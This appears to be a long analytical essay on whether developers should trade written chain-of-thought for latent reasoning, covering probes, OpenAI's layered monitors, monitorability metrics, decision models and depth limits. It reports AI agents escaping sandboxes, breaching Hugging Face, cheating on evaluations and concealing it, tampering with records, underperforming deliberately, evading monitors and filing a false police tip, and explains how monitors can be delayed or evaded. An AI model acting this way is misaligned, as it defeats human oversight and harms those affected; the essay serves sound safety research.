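Probes are hard to adapt to latent reasoning because they need labels. Cunningham and colleagues got their labels from a larger Claude classifier run on the conversations. Nobody can label a latent plan by reading it, so researchers would have to plant plans or label whole runs by their outcome. The probe could still give a low score to a plan that no one foresaw.

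Even familiar content can be hard to recognise in a new setting. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. They addressed this with a probe that uses the highest-scoring positions instead of averaging over all of them. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm, but this averaging could also hide an incriminating step that appears in only one thought.

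### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI described its own screening system on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* lists four layers:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if many alarms are false.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use.
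3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test its explanation.
4. For sensitive work, another investigator compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether they catch unknown kinds of misalignment. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic, which are some of OpenAI's most sensitive work, skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer model.

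OpenAI can skip reading hidden steps because reading text is cheap. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring everything with a model as capable as the original could double the cost, or about one token of reading for every token written. An NLA would require about 500 tokens of reading for every latent step. If the reasoning moved into vectors, the reviewer model would still see tool use and messages but lose one of its main sources of evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says effective monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company is also investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought, according to a statement quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

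### Screening, then reading selectively

The obvious compromise is to run probes on everything and an NLA on whatever they flag. If the probes flag 5.5% of conversations, as Anthropic's did, and the developer adds a random 5% of the rest, the NLA would run on about 10% of conversations. Explaining every latent step in them would slightly exceed the 9% limit from the first example and far exceed the 1.8% limit for an NLA. Explaining only one step in ten would cover about 1% of all steps, which is within both limits.

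This solves the cost problem for behaviour that the probes recognise, provided a few steps are enough to confirm it. A plan that the probes miss will be read only if it falls in the random sample. If the reader always recognises a bad behaviour in a sampled conversation, the behaviour must occur 59 times for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the reader recognises it half the time, it must occur 119 times. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find common problems that nobody predicted, but a single act of sabotage would go unread 95% of the time.

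A developer could also choose what to read based on what the model is about to do. An NLA could explain the last few hundred thoughts before an agent changes its own monitoring code or sends data outside the company, regardless of the probe results. The developer would need to foresee only the actions that would make a plan dangerous, not the plan itself.

Hidden steps would have to be read before the model acts, and a monitor can easily run too late. Diario TI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested the version of OpenAI's monitoring in use until 21 July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found.

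## How good a window is the written reasoning that would be given up?

The fourth premise of the bet is that interpretability tools will reveal at least as much as the text developers give up. That standard is lower than it was a year ago, because models released in 2026 can solve much harder problems without writing anything down and have more control over what they do write. But the text has become less informative mainly on tasks where models write little. It is still fairly informative on tasks that need long written reasoning, which are where latent reasoning would replace it.

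### Why a hard task should leave a record

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from competing AI companies, universities and other organisations, made the best-known case for reading a model's text. They argued that a transformer has to write down its working on hard enough problems, and that the worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging research or copying itself onto outside computers, probably take a lot of planning. A plan to do serious harm should therefore leave a readable record.

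The way companies train reasoning models is another reason to expect the written reasoning to be candid. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer and don't score the reasoning before it. This training may remove signs of harmful intentions from the answers, but it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so those signs can still appear there.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might write down only the harmless steps of its reasoning. They also say it is unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes work, where one easy step could do a lot of damage. On easier tasks, monitoring relies on a model's habit of thinking out loud. It can catch misbehaviour that way, but finding none is not strong evidence of safety.

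They also describe four ways to lose this written record of a model's reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning on correct answers could let the text drift from readable English. Training that scores the text itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could make it a less faithful account of the reasoning. Training on final answers can shape the text indirectly, because the same weights may produce both. Finally, a new architecture could remove the need to write the reasoning down, which is the loss that anyone making the bet accepts.

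### Where it has helped

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, researchers measured how much the text helps. One model did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done. For example, the monitor might have to say whether a hint had influenced the answer, or whether the model had cheated. The score multiplies two rates:

    g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

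A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that read the written reasoning did better than monitors that were given only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

Written reasoning has been useful outside such tests too. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their training rewards have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Other models have revealed in their reasoning that they were only pretending to share their developers' goals. Reading the text also helps developers notice when an evaluation is broken or when a model has realised it is being evaluated.

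In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI used written reasoning in its investigation. Logs of an agent's actions can show what it did, but often not what it was trying to do or whether it knew it had gone too far.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system of probes and reviewer models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

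The replay was a favourable test, since OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had gone wrong. A live case followed in September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the written reasoning contributed, because the system also monitored the agents' actions.

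### What the text leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answers. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones.

Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that failing to mention a hint does not necessarily make a reasoning trace unfaithful. A trace can leave out one influence and still accurately record other steps that led to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the trace false, but it is less reassuring for monitoring, because the omitted influence may be the one a monitor is meant to detect.

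Korbak and colleagues criticize such tests for a different reason. Most use simple questions that a model could answer without writing anything, so they measure its tendency to reason in writing and provide little evidence about tasks where it has to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found similar omissions in newer systems. It ran five models through 475 tests each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or targeting systems unrelated to the task. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and some wrote almost nothing before the step that AISI flagged. When asked afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

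Taking a shortcut may need little thought, so these omissions don't contradict the argument about hard tasks. They do show that a model can misbehave in ways that matter without a long plan. In other cases, some models considered in writing whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. Such reasoning is useful evidence for a monitor.

Outsiders may see even less. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it found that OpenAI's interface didn't consistently provide summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, had no access to the written reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

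### The decline in 2026

As recently as March 2026, the outlook for monitoring written reasoning was good. OpenAI said that models' reasoning was generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and published a study of chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how well a model can change what its written reasoning shows when told to. The tests give a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An earlier model, told not to write "XOR", used the word several times, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times.

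Six months later, Astra scored much higher. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card, as Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to do, even though they were unfavourable. The card also includes AISI's own tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
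| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without writing (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares reasoning traces of similar length because long traces are harder to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones. Even Astra has much less control over its reasoning when the trace is long.

The minutes in the last row measure how long a problem takes a person, not the model. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes on problems that the model gets right 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. In December, AISI put Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes of work for a strong maths-competition student, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models it had tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

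Nobody seems to have expected such a large jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's horizon at roughly three minutes and found that horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 would have taken just over three years.

AISI warned in September that its figure might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* arrives at a similar estimate using a different set of tasks that goes beyond maths. Astra solved nearly all of them, so the paper gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider one of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of the wider range exceeds the 7 minutes the same researchers had forecast for 2028.

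This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument, because fewer tasks now force a model to write. It also makes a safety case based on written reasoning harder to build. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* points out that developers have to show both that a model's text is monitorable and that the model can't cause a catastrophe within a single run. Solving a competition problem is very different from planning sabotage, so a 40-minute horizon doesn't show that Astra could plan sabotage, but it does make that harder to rule out.

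### How much monitors lost with Astra

Higher controllability and a longer time horizon are warning signs. OpenAI also measured monitoring directly, using the g-mean² score. Monitors that read only the written reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that was empty or left out the evidence. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

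In two of the tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, something the researchers had added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The same problem appeared in the hint tests, and longer reasoning didn't solve it.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes some of the gain to quirks in the tests. Monitors that saw both text and actions generally did worse.

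When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection in tests, Astra evaded it more often than Sol, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on evaluations. Monitoring worked much better when a hidden task required written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a coding job, and chose problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see both its text and its actions detected this every time.

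This is the most direct test of the argument about hard tasks, and the result supports it. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, and that a model can also benefit from writing down things that look innocent. Both points limit how far the result extends to other kinds of misbehaviour.

Evidence from real incidents is also fairly reassuring. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, the attempts were still visible in their written reasoning. METR found no evidence that models had successfully falsified their reasoning.

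Astra isn't the only case, since Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might erode in *Loss of Oversight*. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

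### Why the text is getting weaker

In November, OpenAI published a study of what causes these changes. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link each warning sign to different parts of development:

| Stage | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without writing |
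| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Training on text generated by models | Can increase control over written reasoning |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly between eight tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, so developers can't simply avoid doing it. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent.

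OpenAI saw controllability rise during Astra's reinforcement learning, which seems to conflict with the March study, where more reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI said it was still investigating the rise, and was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning by grading it. The effect of this training evidently depends on something else, which leaves some hope that developers can reverse it.

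The role of architecture is also less settled than OpenAI's first statements suggested. The system card says that architectural changes didn't particularly cause the rise in controllability, but the November study links some architectural changes to the other warning sign, reasoning that isn't written down. Astra's looped layers may therefore have helped it solve problems silently even if they didn't increase its control over its written reasoning.

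*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't explain the whole decline. The author would have expected a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general abilities. One suggested explanation for the rest is that pretraining data now contain many discussions of how companies monitor written reasoning. TNW points out that people on both sides of the public argument over Astra had signed the 2025 paper that made the original case.

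The disagreement matters because a decline caused by intelligence alone will continue in every better model, while one caused by training choices may be reversible. Developers can also recover some of the loss. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

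Инк also reports that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. The rise in controllability is therefore clearer than any rise in the harm it might cause.

### What a replacement would have to match

A tool for reading hidden states now needs less accuracy to outperform written reasoning. When Astra writes nothing, even a rough reading of its activations would be an improvement, and on short tasks a tool that missed half of all misbehaviour might still do better than the text.

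But an interpretability tool that only matches the text on average isn't enough, because latent reasoning would remove the text from long tasks too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors reading the text catch 90% of misbehaviour on long tasks and 40% on short ones. If the two kinds of task are equally common, with misbehaviour equally frequent in each, the monitors catch 65% overall. A tool that catches 70% on both would do better overall but miss three times as much misbehaviour on long tasks, where the most elaborate plans should occur.

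AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that monitors typically review both an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Without the text, the most obvious fallback is to watch actions alone, and AISI's results for that approach, as 凤凰网科技 reports them, are worrying. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total for Mythos. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

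The changes that make the written reasoning less informative also make more work for interpretability tools. When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, all the steps it would once have written down are in its activations, where a tool has to find them. This already happens with models that write their reasoning in ordinary language. Continuous thoughts would add more hidden steps.

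Another increase by the same factor as the one from 6 minutes to 40 would take the horizon to nearly four and a half hours. The written reasoning might then reveal little about many dangerous tasks, and developers would need tools for reading activations whether or not they adopted latent reasoning. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It had not said what that limit was when it released Astra.

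## Is expected future readability a sound reason to drop text traces now?

A developer that keeps written reasoning until interpretability tools are ready gives up any benefit from latent reasoning in the meantime, and the tools may never come. Dropping the text early could therefore be a reasonable gamble, even though nobody can yet read latent reasoning properly. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much latent reasoning is worth, how much harm it could do while unreadable, and whether the developer could go back to text if the tools failed.

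### Cheaper and more capable models

Dropping text traces has a clear commercial appeal. Kahn reports that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models, and an opinion column in Mint describes the hope that models could be cheaper and more powerful if they disclosed less about how they worked. Others might benefit too. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence, such as securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. That argument could apply to any design that produces smarter models, although Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

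So far, the gain from looping looks small. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to estimate it in model generations, where one generation is a step like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fable estimated that doubling the layers by looping gains 0.03 of a generation and doubling them with new layers gains about 0.25, with wide variation between tasks. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but it fits developers' finding that looping mostly saves memory. Continuous thoughts might offer more, but nobody appears to have tested them at the scale of a flagship commercial model.

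Large gains would also make monitoring harder, because a model that improves by taking more steps between tokens leaves more steps for a tool to read.

### If the text is fading anyway

Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is much more alarmed, argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that if the decline comes purely from better capabilities, such monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless someone improves it. If it does fail that soon, a developer who dropped the text now would lose very little.

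Pachocki hopes to make written reasoning easier to monitor again, and to combine reading it with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations. He doesn't conclude that expected future readability justifies dropping text traces now. On long tasks, the text still records much of what a monitor needs.

There is some evidence that developers can reverse the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after, respectively, training to shorten it, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor.

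The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to get past a particular one. But reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit the motive behind it. And nobody knows whether the method would work on Astra, whose decline is still partly unexplained.

Even if the decline is permanent, that is not a reason for developers to drop the text early. If written reasoning fades before tools can read hidden states, developers will have neither for a while, and dropping the text sooner would lengthen that period. A weak monitor is also worth keeping alongside another weak one. Suppose a monitor that reads the text catches 60% of misbehaviour and an interpretability tool catches 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%. Without the text, the tool would have to improve from 50% to 80% to match that.

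A related argument is that written reasoning is too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. Even its best-known defenders, Korbak and colleagues, called it fragile because a careless choice in training could ruin it. Companies that depend on it may also neglect sturdier methods. These are good reasons to spend more on interpretability, but that work doesn't require removing the text. Keeping the text helps, because researchers can compare what a tool finds in a model with what the model wrote.

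### Are hidden states harder to fake?

*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* argues that latent reasoning might be safer than text if good tools existed to read it, although its author leans towards thinking it is worse. Many models can control what they write, so they can write a misleading account of their reasoning, whereas a continuous thought has no human-readable version to manipulate. The author also suggests that a model that learns to scheme in its text may come to behave like a liar elsewhere, and that latent reasoning packs an idea into fewer positions, leaving fewer things to interpret.

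A model that writes out its reasoning also has hidden states, so an auditor can compare the two, as Anthropic did when its tools found suspicions that Claude had left out of its written reasoning. A purely latent model gives the auditor no text to compare with its hidden states. Training that penalises whatever a tool flags can make those states misleading, even if the model doesn't set out to fake them.

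The same author describes a practical difficulty that supports the bet better. No available latent reasoning model seemed to do well on diverse tasks, so the author settled for a small one that answers school maths questions. Language tasks would matter much more for safety, because scheming makes sense there. If every developer refuses to build capable latent models, researchers may never learn to read them.

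That is a reason to build such models, but selling them wouldn't do much for research. For instance, outside researchers still can't study Astra's internals. A developer could help far more by training a latent model and one that reasons in text on the same data, then releasing the weights of both.

### Precedent and racing

Many of the strongest objections are about how one company's choice influences other companies. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said of the report about Astra that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". That seems out of proportion to Astra itself, whose extra depth is comparable to adding layers, but it makes more sense as a reaction to losing a norm. Hashim explains that some researchers regard any step that weakens monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want trading monitorability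 for performance to be unthinkable.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn also quotes a reply to Pachocki from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. The reply considered the case where OpenAI itself goes no further, and Kahn presents it as part of the worry about precedent. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to piece together the attack on Hugging Face.

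Buck Shlegeris of Redwood warned that recurrence may also be easy to increase once a company uses it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that The Information compared OpenAI's approach with the model that Geiping and colleagues built, whose users can choose the number of loops. Understanding AI describes the same fear that if a little looping makes a model smarter and cheaper, the next model will probably use more.

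Mowshowitz wants to prevent a race to the bottom, through rules if necessary. He also warns that one could start if people wrongly believe OpenAI is already racing. Pachocki fears the same thing, though the two disagree about how much OpenAI is contributing to the danger.

Mowshowitz's other complaint was that OpenAI had no promising backup plan and used no other techniques for looking inside its models. OpenAI's October description of its probes answers the point about techniques, but only partly answers the one about a backup plan.

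The precedent argument is difficult to test. No other leading developer appears to have announced a looped flagship since September, which might mean that the norm is holding or that competitors are being quiet. In its favor, the argument applies even if Astra isn't dangerous, as long as competitors would follow Astra's example and the public can't easily tell whether they have.

### The open letter

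Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI fired, made a more moderate version of this case in an October open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they recommended that OpenAI preserve the monitorability of frontier models, support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors.

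The three wrote that nobody in the industry yet knows how to safely develop and deploy models that people can't monitor. They argued that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. A company that had another proven way to supervise its models would no longer be relying on monitorability, so it could adopt latent reasoning. But the argument rules out acting on a forecast that such a method will arrive.

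Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that the researchers feared their firing would make former colleagues afraid to speak. That matters for the bet on future readability because outsiders know so little about these architectures that employees may be the only people able to notice when a company has gone beyond what it promised.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokesperson also shared part of a memo in which a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would say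 this whether or not it was true.

The two positions differ on what OpenAI should do before its competitors commit. The letter asks each company to hold back now. OpenAI's statement supports a shared commitment but doesn't promise to act alone in the meantime. A company could sincerely hold that position while its models became steadily harder to monitor.

### Accountability after the fact

In *Suspicious Minds*, a 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability when something goes wrong, and that advances in capability must not make systems less scrutable. They open with incidents from that year, including one in which Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

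In a case like that, investigators would want to know whether the agent knew the tip was false and what it hoped to achieve. Written reasoning sometimes answers both questions, and most people can follow it. A reading of hidden states would come from a specialised tool, quite possibly one made by the company under investigation, and another expert might interpret the same vectors differently. A developer who considers only whether its monitors would prevent harm will overlook this disadvantage of dropping text traces.

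### A simple model of the decision

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose hidden reasoning brings a benefit B in each of N periods, which could be years. After the first period, everyone learns whether interpretability tools can read it, and the chance that they can is p. If they can't, a developer who has already adopted hidden reasoning keeps using it, which does extra harm H compared with monitoring the text. The average results are:

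    adopt now = NB − (1 − p)H
    wait one period, then adopt only if the tools work = p(N − 1)B

Adopting now does better if

    H < NB + pB / (1 − p)

With five periods and a benefit of 1 in each, the limits are as follows:

| Chance that the tools work | Adopt now if H is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.25 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 80% | 9 |
| 95% | 24 |

If interpretability tools have an even chance of working, adopting latent reasoning early makes sense only if the harm is less than six periods of benefit. Someone who is 95% sure the tools will work could accept four times as much harm, so the decision seems to depend heavily on how optimistic one is about interpretability.

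However, this model is too kind to early adoption, because it counts no harm in the first period if the tools eventually work. Hidden reasoning is unreadable during that period either way. Suppose instead that it does harm h in every period in which a developer uses it and nobody can read it:

| | Adopt now | Wait | Advantage of adopting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools work | NB − h | (N − 1)B | B − h |
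| Tools fail | NB − Nh | 0 | N(B − h) |

Adopting now is better in both rows if B is larger than h and worse in both if B is smaller, so the chance that the tools work no longer affects the choice. A developer should wait if they think a year of unreadable reasoning does more harm than good, even if the tools are 95% likely to arrive next year. If they think it does more good than harm, they should adopt it now, even if the tools will never arrive.

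For example, suppose the harm is 2 per period, for a total of 10 over five periods, and the chance of success is 95%. In the first model, adopting now wins by 4.5 to 3.8. If we also count the harm done before the tools arrive, it loses by 2.6 to 3.8.

The forecast matters again if the harm grows over time, as it might if models become more capable. The first period could then be fairly safe, and an early adopter would be betting that the tools arrive before dangerous models. But a developer could adopt hidden reasoning now and return to text after one period if the tools had failed. The choice would then depend only on the benefit and harm in that first period.

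The forecast therefore matters mainly if a developer couldn't or wouldn't return to text traces later, so the critics' arguments about precedent and racing are central to the decision. By then, a company might have built its products and training methods around hidden reasoning, and its competitors might have done the same. The harder it is to return to text, the more the decision depends on the forecast, which nobody can make with much confidence.

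### Rivals, disasters and bad tests

Competition gives each developer a stronger reason not to wait. If a developer that waits also loses business worth C to its rivals, the limit on H in the first model rises by C / (1 − p). With C equal to 1, it goes from 6 to 8 at even odds and from 24 to 44 at 95%. But most of what the developer loses goes to a competitor, so avoiding that loss does not benefit society as a whole. If all the developers wait, none of them loses this business. This is the best argument for OpenAI's view that the commitment has to cover the whole industry.

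A developer also receives much of the benefit, while other people suffer much of the harm. At even odds, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm would go ahead as long as the total harm was below 60, which is ten times the limit in the table.

Returning to text afterwards doesn't undo irreversible harm. Suppose H is a disaster that would cancel out 1,000 periods of benefit. Even under the first model's generous assumptions, dropping text traces would then make sense only if the tools had a more than 99.9% chance of working. Given how often experts have changed their minds about interpretability, nobody could justify that much confidence. Many people would also refuse to average such a disaster with ordinary benefits.

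Waiting has its own weakness because somebody has to decide whether the tools work. Let f be the chance that a test wrongly approves tools that have failed, and let H be a one-time loss of 10 from a disaster. At even odds, with the other numbers unchanged, adopting now averages 0 and waiting averages 2 − 3f. If the test wrongly approves one failed tool in ten, waiting is still much better, averaging 1.7. If it approves more than two in three, waiting is worse than adopting now, because the developer usually ends up with the same unreadable model and has lost a period of benefit.

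A test is weaker if it can be repeated until the tools pass. If useless tools have a 10% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. A company that waits for the tools to pass should therefore say in advance how many attempts it will allow.

### Limits on hidden steps

One compromise between keeping today's designs and dropping text altogether is to cap opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues present this depth as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. A developer can calculate it before paying for a large training run.

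Redwood Research asks only that companies disclose the depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, perhaps as a multiple of a public model's depth. Outsiders could verify the figures through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing the architecture. Redwood wants to include prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in its development.

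The forum post *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* objects to numerical limits in general. The taboo on nuclear weapons covers every use, and an athlete who dopes only in training is still doping. Such categorical rules are easier for people to understand and enforce than limits on amounts. A limit can also creep upwards. If each new generation of models can be up to twice as deep as the last, depth could grow 32-fold in five generations without anyone breaking the rule.

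A flat ban needs a clear category, though, and looping isn't a good one, because a developer could reach the same depth by adding new layers instead. According to the post, "whatever reduces monitorability" is an even more unnatural category to ban.

A better line might separate designs whose hidden chain has a fixed maximum length from those whose chain can keep growing as the model works. Continuous thoughts belong to the second group, and *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that some looped models might too if their passes share a cache. A rule would therefore have to be based on the length of the longest hidden path through the whole computation, not the number of loops. Developers could ban designs with no maximum and set a cap for the rest.

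Even a well-drafted depth rule would miss some routes to hidden reasoning. Redwood notes that AI agents could communicate in vectors by exchanging parts of their caches, which would add little depth, so it wants companies to disclose how their agents communicate. The forum page on cache sharing also mentions continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Storing what the model learns in vectors instead of text files may be another, more tempting route.

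Depth is also a poor measure of how much a smarter model can do in the same number of steps. Redwood suggests a second measurement, in which a company estimates how much a new design improves what a model can do without writing and compares that with how much it improves the model overall. This comparison would identify a design that mainly improves problem-solving without writing, even if its depth looked normal.

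### Keeping the text, or keeping latent models in the laboratory

A model could also keep writing text while passing some information forward in vectors. The text remains a useful record only if the reasoning still depends on it. Developers could check this by disabling the vector channel and measuring how much worse the model does on long tasks. If it does nearly as well, the text probably still carries most of the information the reasoning needs. If its performance collapses, a fluent written explanation is much less reassuring. The check is imperfect because a model may fail without the channel for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.

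Building latent models only for research would answer the complaint that interpretability researchers have nothing good to study. But keeping a model unreleased isn't enough to limit it to research. O'Keefe and Winter describe the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack as internal. A company could also use an unreleased latent model to write its code or design its next model, which would carry many of the same risks as releasing it.

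One possible boundary is Redwood's definition of a model near the frontier, which covers general-purpose internal models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. Developers could freely build latent models below that level and share them with outside researchers, but require a readability test for anything above it. But tools that work on the smaller models may fail on larger ones, so developers would still have to test the large model itself.

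### Testing before release

Redwood has sketched what such a test could look like for written reasoning, and the same plan would suit hidden states. As in the test Hubinger proposed, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret malicious one. Redwood's testers push it progressively harder to complete the secret one undetected:

1. They simply tell the model to avoid the monitor.
2. They search for the prompt that helps it most.
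3. They fine-tune it to do the secret task covertly.
4. They might then train it heavily for the same purpose.

Some fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the earlier versions. Redwood also wants testers to examine misbehaviour from real use and look for the largest reasoning steps the model left unwritten. For a latent model, testers could check which of those steps an interpretability tool recovers. This would partly answer the objection that planted tasks cover only the behaviour testers thought of.

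OpenAI has begun to do something like this, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work for four months on four claims about OpenAI's models. One claim is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs.

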